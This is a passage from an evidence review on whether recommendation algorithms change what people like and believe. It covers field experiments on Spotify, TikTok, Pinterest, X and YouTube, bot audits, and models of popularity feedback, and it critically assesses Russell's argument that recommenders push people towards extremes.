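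A second test measured how quickly people sorted the names of electronic genres together with pleasant or unpleasant words, which is meant to reveal attitudes they might not report. Their associations moved slightly towards neutral and remained closer to neutral a month later. The mere-exposure effect would predict warmer associations. But listeners were never told during the sessions which genres they were hearing, so names such as "vaporwave" may have meant little to them.

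The change in openness did not differ significantly between the two groups, and neither did the change in associations, so the results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that diversity made listeners more open. There was also no control group that heard no electronic music, so the small changes could have come from answering the same questions six times or from wanting to please the researchers. At the end, participants rated their openness before the study at about 2.9 out of 5 and their openness after it at 3.5. But most had said at the start that they would happily listen to an hour of electronic music twice a week, so they may have misremembered how reluctant they were.

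Beliefs about the music changed more than attitudes did. Before the sessions, 79% of the group that heard varied genres disagreed that electronic music makes much use of acoustic instruments. Afterwards only about half did, and that was still true a month later. The trance group, which had heard hardly any acoustic instruments, barely changed its view.

Variety also made people more curious. After each session, listeners could open a playlist of the full tracks, but they weren't paid for the extra time. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group opened it, compared with 9 in the trance group. But the varied group seemed to like the music slightly less, and some of its members opened playlists for sessions they had disliked. A platform that recorded only clicks could easily mistake this curiosity for a new taste.

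### How far tastes move, and for how long

The biggest shifts in these experiments are in reported enjoyment, and they happen within minutes. Hekkert's 0.2 points per showing is about 3% of the scale's range. If each of fifteen showings added as much, a person would move from strong dislike to indifference, but boredom makes such a steady increase unlikely. The evidence that attitudes change over weeks is much weaker, and the only follow-up a month later found no reliable increase in openness.

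Even if changes in taste fade within a month, the feed of someone who opens an app every day can renew them before they wear off. In the model that combines mere exposure with a pull back to the baseline, the user stays close to the item for as long as the system keeps showing it. A platform could therefore benefit from a temporary change in taste for as long as the user keeps coming back.

A few encounters with something unfamiliar tend to increase liking, while repetition in quick succession tends to reduce enjoyment. Neither effect favours extreme content in itself, so mere exposure could draw someone towards a bland song as easily as towards an angry video. But researchers chose the material in these experiments, whereas a recommender selects from millions of items and can track how each person responds. It may therefore find combinations of people and content that produce larger changes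 than the averages here. It can also do this over years, and a four-week experiment would not detect a taste that takes years to acquire.

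## Do recommendations change what people later listen to and watch?

Entertainment platforms can experiment on far more people than a psychology laboratory can, and can follow them for months. But it is hard to tell whether the people have changed or only their feeds have. A football fan whose app starts recommending chess may watch more of it simply because it is recommended. A better test is whether he still watches more chess than similar fans who didn't get those recommendations, once the app gives everyone the same feed again. But if the app keeps recommending chess to him because of his earlier clicks, the feed alone may still explain the extra viewing.

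### Two weeks of podcast recommendations

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, report an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast in the app. For two weeks in spring 2019, Spotify showed them a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the home page. About half, chosen at random, got podcasts that a neural network had picked based on their music listening and demographic details. The others got the ten podcasts most popular with people of their gender, age group and country.

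While the shelf was up, 4.8% of the popularity group and 6.5% of the personalized group played at least one podcast. The personalized group averaged 0.099 streams per user, 28.9% more than the popularity group's 0.077. The whole increase came from people who would not otherwise have played a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

To measure individual diversity, meaning how varied one person's consumption is, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

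H = −Σ s × ln(s)

Here s is the share of a person's streams in each of 13 podcast categories. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who divides their listening equally between comedy and sport scores 0.69. Among people who played anything, the average score was 11.5% lower in the personalized group. Personalization also changed who listened, so the listeners in the two groups are not directly comparable, but the researchers estimate that the score fell by 11.3% among people who would have listened in either group.

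However, the typical listener played only one or two podcasts, so the score depends heavily on how creators label their shows. A single podcast with four category labels scores 1.39, twice the score of the even mix of comedy and sport. Holtz and colleagues cannot say how much of the fall came from people choosing podcasts with fewer labels.

Listeners became less like one another. The researchers measured how far each listener's mix of categories was from the average mix, and this distance rose by 5.96%. They call this aggregate diversity, though it is closer to the opposite of homogenization. The term usually means how widely consumption is spread over items, which also increased. Among the top 1,000 podcasts, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.692 to 0.642, where 0 means every podcast gets the same number of streams and a value close to 1 means one podcast gets them all.

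The shelf appeared only on the home page, but people in the personalized group also behaved differently in the rest of the app:

| Effect of personalization | Streams from the home page | Streams from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +55.8% | +10.5% |
| Variety within a listener's podcasts | −17.7% | −3.3% |
| Differences between listeners | +14.0% | no significant change |

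Holtz and colleagues take the second column as a sign that recommendations can affect what people seek out for themselves, and potentially their preferences. A simpler explanation is that Spotify hid the shelf as soon as someone had played a podcast, so anyone who wanted the next episode may have had to find it through search or their own library. They could have done that just by remembering the show, without any change in taste.

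### What happened when the shelf came down

Holtz and colleagues followed the same people until mid-July. The differences in streams and in both kinds of diversity shrank quickly on the home page and elsewhere in the app, and some disappeared. The researchers conclude that people went back to listening as they would have without the experiment.

The later part of the follow-up is hard to interpret because in late May Spotify gave everyone the personalized shelf, in a less prominent position. After that, the gap between the groups could have closed because the shelf was also changing what the popularity group listened to. The first weeks of May are a better test because Spotify had taken the shelf down for both groups.

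Even in those weeks, the experiment tested only a small intervention. Most people in the personalized group never played a podcast, and those who did stopped seeing the shelf after their first one. The neural network also picked podcasts to suit tastes that people already had. The experiment is good evidence that briefly improving recommendations doesn't create a lasting podcast habit in most people, but it provides little evidence about the effects of following personalized recommendations for five years.

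Other field experiments have found different effects on diversity while recommendations are in use. Holtz and colleagues cite one by Claussen and colleagues on a news site, where personalization narrowed individual reading even in sections that were not personalized. They also cite one by Lee and Hosanagar, where recommendations left individual diversity the same or slightly higher but reduced aggregate diversity. For example, if four people who each bought a different product all start buying the same two, each person buys a wider variety, but the group buys two products instead of four. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the algorithm, the setting and the measure of diversity all affect the result.

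### Is algorithmic listening narrower?

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020), Anderson, Maystre and colleagues analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. They represented each song as a vector of 40 numbers, so that songs that often appear on the same playlists are close together. A listener's score is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the songs they played and the average of those vectors. Someone who plays only one song scores 1, and someone who splits their plays equally between two songs with vectors at right angles scores 0.71. The researchers call people with high scores specialists and people with low scores generalists.

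Each subscriber received separate diversity scores for organic and programmed listening. Organic listening comes from searches, the user's own collection and playlists by other users. Programmed listening comes from personalized playlists and automatic radio stations, but also from charts and playlists by editors. For the vast majority of subscribers, programmed listening was less diverse.

This is a correlation, and people's reasons for listening could explain it. Suppose a woman puts on an automatic piano station while she works and searches for unfamiliar music at weekends. Her programmed listening is much narrower than her organic listening, but she would want quiet piano music at work even if the station didn't exist. Anderson and colleagues raise this possibility, and say the algorithms may instead push people towards narrower listening. They can't distinguish the two explanations with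 their data.

They also compared July 2018 with July 2019. People whose listening had become more diverse were playing relatively more from their own playlists and less from every kind of programmed source. Again, something else may have caused both changes. For example, someone who befriends a record collector might start building playlists and listening more broadly, even if the algorithm had never narrowed their listening.

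The diversity of people's listening was fairly stable over the year. People's diversity scores in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with their scores the following month and 0.56 with their scores a year later. Recommendations could still have had an effect, because the researchers ranked people against others who listened equally often, and those ranks would not have changed if everyone's listening had narrowed by the same amount.

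The paper's randomized experiment tested how specialists, who listen narrowly, and generalists, who listen broadly, respond to different song rankings. It didn't test whether a ranking makes anyone's listening narrower. For one week, Spotify varied the order of songs in seven playlists, each devoted to a decade of music, for 540,000 users of its free version. One group got the most popular songs first, another got the songs closest to their past listening first, and a third got an order chosen by a neural network. Ordering by closeness instead of popularity raised streams by 25.7% among specialists and 10.0% among generalists. Replacing closeness with the neural network cut specialists' skips by 9.8% and barely affected generalists' skips.

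The result still bears on Russell's argument, since specialists were easier to satisfy in the short run, but they were also more likely to leave. Among the least active subscribers, specialists were about 25 percentage points more likely than generalists to have left a year later. Among the most active free users, generalists were 35 points more likely to become paying subscribers. If broad listening causes people to stay, a platform planning a year ahead would have a reason to broaden its users' tastes. But broad listening may only be a sign that someone loves music, in which case the platform would gain nothing by broadening other people's listening.

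### A campaign that retrained the recommender

In the Spotify podcast experiment, the recommendations stayed fixed. On most platforms they respond to what people do, which can make a temporary change in behavior last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an example from one of China's largest short-video apps. In spring 2022, the company asked 28 celebrities to record clips, most of them under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

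The app added a small bonus to the scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one of the clips, so the campaign promoted at most one to each person. The app shows a typical user about 400 videos a day. The campaign lasted about a week, and in a sample of 200,000 people, 18.5% of the treated group and 2.3% of the control group received at least one of these clips during it.

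The treated group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Among people who never opened the app at night, there was no difference. In each of the eight weeks after the campaign, the treated group's night use was still about 3.6% to 6.9% higher, and its total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little data that could correct the error. The campaign supplied that data, and the app kept using it after the bonus ended. On this account, the campaign changed the app's estimate of users' tastes but not the tastes themselves. In the football example, the man would have liked chess all along, and the app would have detected this only by accident.

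To test this, the researchers broke down what people watched:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommendations played

The system controls how many videos are recommended, but a change in the share that people play could come from the users. After the campaign, recommendations shifted towards categories that celebrity fans had tended to get before it, such as games, anime and sport. People also became more likely to play recommended videos, but this increase was spread across almost all categories and did not follow the same pattern. Luo and colleagues infer that the app had become better at choosing videos within each category. They argue that if the clips had acted as advertisements for celebrity content, the increase should have been largest for related videos.

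The shifts in the feed are very small, though. Games rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07% over the following eight weeks, a relative increase of 3.9%. Celebrity entertainment itself rose by a relative 0.6%, or about a hundredth of a percentage point. The app also uses the time of day when it scores videos, so people who were staying up later may have received more games and anime because of the hour, even if the app's estimate of their tastes hadn't changed.

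The theory also predicted that the feed would change most for people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the app's predictions of their tastes would be least certain. The estimates have roughly this pattern, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant.

Habit is a plausible alternative explanation. Someone who stays up with the app for a week may keep doing so, and the effect on night use did fade over the next two months. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would lead people to repeat what they already watched, but these feeds changed across many categories. They also point out that people didn't watch more live broadcasts, which come from a different part of the app. They concede that they can't fully rule out that people became more attached to the app in general. The size of the effect is puzzling under any explanation, because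 their estimate implies that the campaign nearly doubled night use among people who received a clip because of it.

The company could distinguish between the explanations by restoring its records for a random half of the treated users to what they were before the campaign. If these users' use fell back at once, the recommender had been sustaining the increase. If it stayed high after their feed reverted, the users' habits, beliefs or tastes had changed.

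Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* reports on an audit of TikTok's main feed, the For You page, by computer scientists at Northwestern University. When users signalled that they didn't want a kind of video, the feed changed for a while, then gradually changed back unless they kept repeating the signal. A researcher who looked only at viewing records might conclude that these people had lost interest in a topic and then regained it, when only the feed had changed.

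### Nine months on Pinterest

*Designing Inclusive Platforms* reports an experiment on about 639,000 users of Pinterest, a site where people find and save images. When someone clicks on an image, Pinterest shows similar ones below it. Its software had treated skin tone as part of visual similarity, so a click on a dress worn by a light-skinned model led mostly to more light-skinned models. For four weeks in spring 2023, Pinterest showed a random half of the users a more even mix of skin tones after they clicked on fashion images.

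The new mix raised the share of images with darker skin tones by about 33%, and users saved about 15% more of them. The total number of saves stayed the same. The paper argues that users were expressing real preferences and not just saving whatever they were shown, because they didn't hide more images and the save rate for darker-skinned images, calculated over individual searches, went up. But the overall figures imply that each showing of these images led to about 14% fewer saves on average, since saves rose less than exposure.

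The clearest benefit went to users who already liked images of darker-skinned people and whom the old feed had served badly. Total saves were about 11% higher among users who, before the experiment, had seen the most varied images and had saved the most images of darker-skinned people relative to the number of images they saw.

The paper says the effects persisted for nine months, but users were still seeing the new mix throughout that time. Pinterest introduced it for everyone in May 2023, and nine months later the researchers looked at about 800,000 other users. They still saved a more varied set of images than the original control group had, though the difference was smaller than in the experiment. By then everyone had the new mix, so there was no current control group, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison can't establish cause and effect. The result does make it less likely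 that users were only responding to the novelty of the new mix. To find out whether tastes had changed, Pinterest would have to return a random group to the old mix and see whether they searched for darker-skinned models more often than they used to.

### Discovery without follow-up

Experiments that change what people discover often have large effects while they run. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, got the site to recommend more news. The share of news rose by 12 percentage points in the feed and by 16 points in viewing, according to *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which uses the experiment to check a simulation. The two groups had different feeds, so the extra viewing doesn't show that anyone became more interested in news.

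The same limit applies to *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026). In a 21-day test, a new source of recommendations raised people's listening outside their usual habits by 5.4%. Listening of this kind to shows that were new to them rose by 14.3%. Spotify measured both while the new recommendations were on. *Breaking the Loop* (2026), which reports tests of fresher recommendations on YouTube Music's home page, says two weeks is too short to show whether listeners' repertoires grow.

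*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a method for recommending podcasts according to how many days people listen to a show in the 60 days after they discover it. The researchers developed the method using Spotify's records of 8.77 million discoveries of new shows in 2021 and 2022. People listened to these shows on 26 million days in total, or about three days per discovery, which includes the day of discovery and about two more days over two months.

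Some people in that average became regular listeners, and the researchers want to find the shows that lead to this. In simulations based on these records, an algorithm that learned only from whether people came back the next day chose much worse shows than one that used the listening data as it arrived over the 60 days. Rewarding a recommender for two months of listening, rather than for immediate clicks, also rewards it for picking shows that people grow to like. But the reward is the same whether someone returns because their taste has changed, because the show suits a taste they already had, or because the home page keeps offering it.

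## Do recommendation algorithms shift political attitudes?

Researchers can't tell from viewing records whether a user's tastes changed or the feed did, but they can ask users what they think in a survey. They have done this mostly for politics, where they can test Russell's claim that recommenders push people towards the extremes.

Suppose political views run from −1 on the far left to 1 on the far right. If a woman at −0.5 and a man at 0.5 both move 0.1 to the right, their positions have changed, but they are as far apart as before. If she instead moves to −0.6 and he moves to 0.6, both have become more extreme. They could also come to dislike each other's party more without changing their minds about any policy. Political scientists call this hostility affective polarization and usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

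### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on active X users in the United States in the summer of 2023. At the time, users could choose between the For You timeline, which X's algorithm ranked, and a chronological timeline of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two timelines and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

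About three quarters of the participants had used the algorithmic timeline before the experiment, so they either kept the algorithm on or turned it off. The rest had used the chronological timeline, so they either turned the algorithm on or left it off.

The researchers combined the answers about policy priorities and current events into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved this index by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Some of the individual outcomes are easier to picture:

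| Share of users who | Stayed on the chronological timeline | Turned the algorithm on |
|---|---|---|
| found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| were unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Turning the algorithm off moved the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A small sample can't explain the lack of effect, because about 3,800 people took part in this comparison and only about 1,200 in the one where the algorithm was turned on. Turning the algorithm on or off didn't affect affective polarization or which party people identified with.

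During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced users' algorithmic Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones and detected no effect on political attitudes or polarization.

### Why the effect may outlast the algorithm

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two timelines. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic timeline than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were only 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organizations were 58% less common.

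People who turned the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. Because the chronological timeline consists of posts from followed accounts, these choices would affect what people saw even if they turned the algorithm off again. Gauthier and colleagues found that the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological timeline was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%, for people who had turned the algorithm on than for those who had not.

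This could explain why turning the algorithm off had no effect. People who had used it for years had already chosen whom to follow under its influence, and they kept following those accounts without it. If the algorithm had changed their views, it had done so before the experiment began.

The explanation fits the data, but no participant turned the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again, so the researchers did not observe whether the new views would last. People who prefer a chronological timeline may also react differently to the same posts than other users do, perhaps because they want more control over what they see. Adjusting for age, education and other demographic differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by turning the algorithm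 on and then off for the same people, and having a random half of them unfollow the accounts they added while it was on. If only that half returned to their old views, it would show that the accounts had sustained the change.

### A shift in position

X's algorithm moved the average user to the right but had little effect on Democrats' views. This is poor evidence for Russell's premise about extremism, because a recommender that performed better with extreme users of either kind would be as likely to push Democrats to the left as Republicans to the right.

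Most of the movement came from Republicans and independents, though, so some people who already leaned right probably moved further right, and the gap between the parties on these issues may have grown. The sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment with young, mostly liberal participants during the 2024 US election campaign. Those who spent more time on social media moved towards the centre, becoming somewhat more conservative. The researchers' leading explanation is that the political content participants saw was balanced between the parties, which put it to the right of their own views. Progressive creators, by contrast, moved people's policy views to the left. In both cases, people moved towards the content they watched, whether or not it was extreme.

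It is also unclear how much of the change on X was a change in preferences. Someone who sees fewer news reports and more posts by activists may reach a different conclusion about a criminal investigation without any change in what they care about. Ranking immigration above other issues seems more like a preference, but it could result from a new belief about how many people are crossing the border.

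The experiment doesn't show why X's algorithm favoured conservative posts. Posts in the algorithmic timeline had about 13,200 likes on average, compared with 2,800 in the chronological one, so the algorithm could have favoured conservative posts as a by-product of selecting popular ones. It could also reflect the priorities of X's owner, Elon Musk, although an earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company. Either explanation could be true even if the algorithm gained nothing from changing users' attitudes.

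### More partisan recommendations on a copy of YouTube

The X experiment compared two complete timelines, which differed in many ways. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, changed only the political balance of the recommendations. They built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it, with 8,883 people in total.

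In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from four real YouTube recommendations. One group got three recommendations on the same side as the video they had just watched, while the other got two from each side. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, and moderates began with a side chosen at random. The researchers measured participants' views on the issue a week before the videos and again right after them, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

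The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and sometimes how long they stayed. In one experiment on the minimum wage, they led moderates who had started with a liberal video to stay on the site 7.3 minutes longer, a large difference when the average session lasted 23 minutes.

Attitudes barely changed. Nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The exceptions came from the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. A shift of 0.03 is equivalent to about one person in eight moving one step on every five-point question.

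The slanted recommendations were a fairly weak treatment because they followed the last video watched, so anyone who picked a video from the other side then got three more from that side. If people picked at random, the chance of watching a video from the starting side would be 75% at the first choice, 62.5% at the second, then 56% and 53%. That averages 62%, compared with 50% for the balanced recommendations, a difference of about half a video over four choices. The actual difference was about half a video for conservatives and about a quarter of a video for liberals. Such a small change in viewing would probably not have a large effect on anyone's politics.

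The fourth experiment was a stronger test. Liu and colleagues gave people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became steadily more extreme. The increasingly extreme sequences had no detectable additional effect on attitudes. Which side the videos took did affect moderates' attitudes, so the videos could persuade people.

Escalation may also be rare on YouTube itself. When the researchers analysed transcripts of videos the site actually recommended, they found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. But they collected these recommendations without a viewing history, and other researchers have found that recommendations become slightly more extreme for accounts with one.

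Two field experiments also changed what people watched without detectably changing their attitudes. One is the experiment from the previous section that got YouTube to recommend more news. The other, from *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026), involved young adults at a large American university. Watching political influencers increased their negative emotions but did not seem to affect their political attitudes.

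### Moving hostile posts up or down

Researchers have had more success changing how people feel about the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked people's For You timelines on X without the company's help. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

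The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent each batch of posts to a language model before displaying it. The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention.

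After three days with no changes, the researchers altered the timelines for seven days. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the timelines of a random half of the participants, which cut their exposure by 91%. In a second, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's side, which raised exposure by 23%.

The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. The researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming, for example, runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

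Piccardi and colleagues say these effects are as large as three or more years of the long-run rise in hostility between American parties. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that a two-degree effect is meaningful in polarization research. For an individual, though, two degrees is the difference between rating the other party 30 and 32.

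Some of the effect may have been a passing mood. In short surveys inside the timeline, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions in the survey after the experiment. They did not measure whether the warmer feelings towards the other party lasted beyond the following day.

The experiment shows that hostile posts can make people more hostile. Russell's argument also depends on the software promoting such posts because they raise engagement, and the evidence for that is mixed. Participants engaged more with political posts than with other posts, so a system that maximizes engagement would probably show them more politics. But they didn't engage more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones, and hiding most of the hostile posts had no significant effect on time spent, reposts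 or likes. The experiment was too small to detect a drop of one or two percent in these measures, which would still matter to a company.

These results are compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that X's algorithm had no effect on affective polarization. They compared the algorithm with a chronological timeline, which can also contain many hostile posts, while the browser extension hid 90% of hostile posts.

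### What automated accounts can measure

Researchers also run audits, in which they program bots to use a platform as people would and record what it recommends. Because they control what each bot watches, they can compare the recommendations given to accounts with different interests.

In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran bots that watched and liked only videos about gaming, food or both, and followed only their creators. TikTok usually began recommending many more matching videos within a bot's first 200 videos. Overall, about 67% of the videos shown to the gaming bots were about gaming. As the share of matching videos rose, the variety of hashtags fell, although the bots' interests never changed.

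Political audits work the same way. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, completed 323 week-long bot runs in three states. Each partisan bot first watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, then whatever TikTok recommended. Republican bots received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic bots did from theirs. Democratic bots received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican bots did, largely videos attacking Democrats.

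The popularity of the videos did not explain this gap, but the choice of videos used to train the bots might. Eight of the twelve Democratic accounts used for training belonged to officeholders, while the Republican accounts more often belonged to independent creators, and TikTok may group viewers partly by the kind of account they watch. The researchers could classify only videos with English transcripts, which made up about a quarter of all recommendations.

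A later audit by Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, found a drift in the other direction. It used 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. TikTok strongly reinforced an interest in US politics, but its recommendations on the topic drifted towards left-leaning videos. For accounts interested in vaccines or climate change, TikTok tended to recommend neutral content. The researchers suggest that events in the United States may explain the political drift. Changes in the algorithm or in what people were posting could have contributed too, so neither audit establishes a permanent political bias.

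*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, 2024) examines how much extreme content people would have watched on YouTube without its recommendations. The study compared bots that reproduced real people's viewing with "counterfactual" bots that chose videos by fixed rules. Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers, wrote in a post summarising the result that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than they usually do (quoted in Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*).

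People who watch radical videos on YouTube seem to choose more of them than the algorithm alone would recommend. This weakens the claim that YouTube currently steers people towards radical content. But it doesn't show where their interest came from, because earlier recommendations could have helped create the tastes that the bots copied.

Audits that use bots can't show whether recommendations shift political attitudes, because bots have no attitudes to change. Ibrahim and colleagues say their audit measured exposure, not its effects on attitudes. They also surveyed 1,008 TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing more content from their own side. This supports the audit's findings about the feed, but the survey did not test whether the feed had changed anyone's views.

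### Could these experiments miss slow or early effects?

A common reply to small or null results is that radicalization takes years. This is a strong objection to the YouTube experiments, since 23 minutes of viewing can't show the effect of a decade of viewing. Liu and colleagues point out that other experiments have changed political attitudes with videos of about a minute, so a short exposure can have an effect. But those experiments don't show whether small effects build up over time.

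The longest experiment gives little sign that recommendation algorithms shift political attitudes. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. They randomly assigned 9,386 participants to keep their normal feeds or see one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and another added news from a range of reliable sources.

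Together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues found a change of 2.1 degrees after one week. At that rate, six months would have produced a change of about 55 degrees.

The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Stray and colleagues tested milder changes, measured a slightly different outcome and could not alter what participants saw on their phones. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Even so, a large cumulative effect should have been visible. The researchers think six months was long enough for the effects to level off, because industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. But that experience concerns how people use a platform, and political attitudes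 may change more slowly.

The same experiment suggests that platforms may not need polarization to keep people engaged. The alternative feeds reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased daily use of X by 0.32 minutes. Participants shown these less polarizing feeds also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

The evidence is better for early effects that later experiments miss. Gauthier and colleagues found an asymmetry that one would expect if most of the effect came early and lasted. The Meta study only turned the algorithm off, so its null result can't rule out an effect from years before. Platforms also change their software. Liu and colleagues accept that YouTube's recommendations may once have radicalized people and that the company may since have fixed the problem.

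Averages could also hide large changes in a few people. Suppose recommendations moved 2% of viewers by 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, from the middle to the far end. The average would move by only 0.01, which is less than the YouTube experiments could reliably detect, but on a platform with two billion users, 2% is 40 million people. Liu and colleagues looked for larger effects by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none, but vulnerable people may not share any trait that surveys measure.

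Finally, all these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people while everyone around them kept the old ones. If a platform changed everybody's feed, a user's friends might also post different things, and creators might adapt their work to the new ranking. Stray and colleagues expect the effects to be larger in that case. To measure early effects, a company could give a random group of new users a chronological feed from their first day and survey them for several years. To include the effects of friends and creators, it would have to randomize whole towns or countries instead of individuals.

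## Is taste in music and video becoming more uniform?

A platform that changed everybody's feed at once could make people's tastes more alike without narrowing what any one person listens to or watches. To find out whether taste is becoming more uniform, researchers have to compare people with one another as well as with their earlier selves.

### Varied people in a uniform crowd

Suppose four people listen to music for the same amount of time, and each divides that time equally between the artists they play. The table shows three possible patterns. Overlap, calculated as in the study by Chaney and colleagues, ranges from 0% for no shared artists to 100% for identical lists.

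| Pattern | Artists per person | Artists played by the group | Overlap between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person plays two artists nobody else plays | 2 | 8 | 0% |
| Everyone plays the same four artists | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Everyone plays the same eight artists | 8 | 8 | 100% |

If the group moves from the first pattern to the second, each person's listening becomes twice as varied, but everyone plays the same artists and the group plays half as many in total. The Spotify podcast experiment by Holtz and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction, with each person's listening becoming less varied and the group's becoming more varied.

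Aggregate diversity doesn't measure how alike people are. In both the first and third patterns, each artist gets an eighth of the listening, so the two groups would produce identical charts, even though people in the first group have no artists in common and people in the third listen to exactly the same ones.

*Online Monoculture and the End of the Niche* (Slee, 2009) uses a simulation of 48 customers and 48 products to show that recommendations can broaden each customer's choices while making the group's choices more uniform. When the software recommended whatever was most popular among all 48 customers, each customer tried 3.5 products on average, and a single product received more than 1,500 of the 3,600 choices. When it pooled the choices of only two customers at a time, each customer tried 2.4 products on average, and no product received more than a tenth of the choices. Slee compares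 the customers in the larger pool to people who can see further than before but are all standing on the same hilltop. He picked these two runs to illustrate the effect, so they show only that it can happen.

### How popularity feeds on itself

*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) made an influential argument that recommenders favour hits. A system that learns from past sales can't recommend a product that has hardly sold, even if people would like it. Products that are already popular are recommended more, so they sell more and are then recommended even more.

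Their simplest model has two products, A and B. Suppose customers would choose A 60% of the time on their own, but 40% of the time they accept a recommendation, which is always for the product that has sold more so far. If A is ahead, the next customer buys it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76. If A is behind, the probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In both cases the leading product is more likely to be bought next, so A ends up with 76% or 36% of sales, depending on what the first few customers happen to buy. In the second case B outsells A, even though most customers would have chosen A on their own and nobody's taste has changed.

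A strong enough preference prevents this. If customers would choose A 90% of the time, A would still get 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of sales while it was behind, so it would eventually catch up.

Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 consumers and 50 products, again with fixed tastes. Consumers start out knowing about only some of the products. A recommendation makes them aware of a product and temporarily makes them more likely to buy it. The researchers compared two recommenders over 1,000 runs, using the Gini coefficient, which rises as sales become more concentrated:

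| Recommender | Gini coefficient of sales | Different products bought per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 1.67 |
| Recommends what is most popular among similar customers | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| Does the same, but marks down products that are popular with everyone | 0.74 | 1.83 |

The second recommender made each person's purchases more varied while concentrating sales slightly, though sales became less concentrated in 17% of runs.

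The result also depends on what the recommender replaces. A list of the five best-sellers produced a higher Gini coefficient (0.85) than either recommender. The same recommender could therefore concentrate sales in a shop that had given no suggestions and spread them out in a shop that had displayed a best-seller list.

### Eight histories of the same songs

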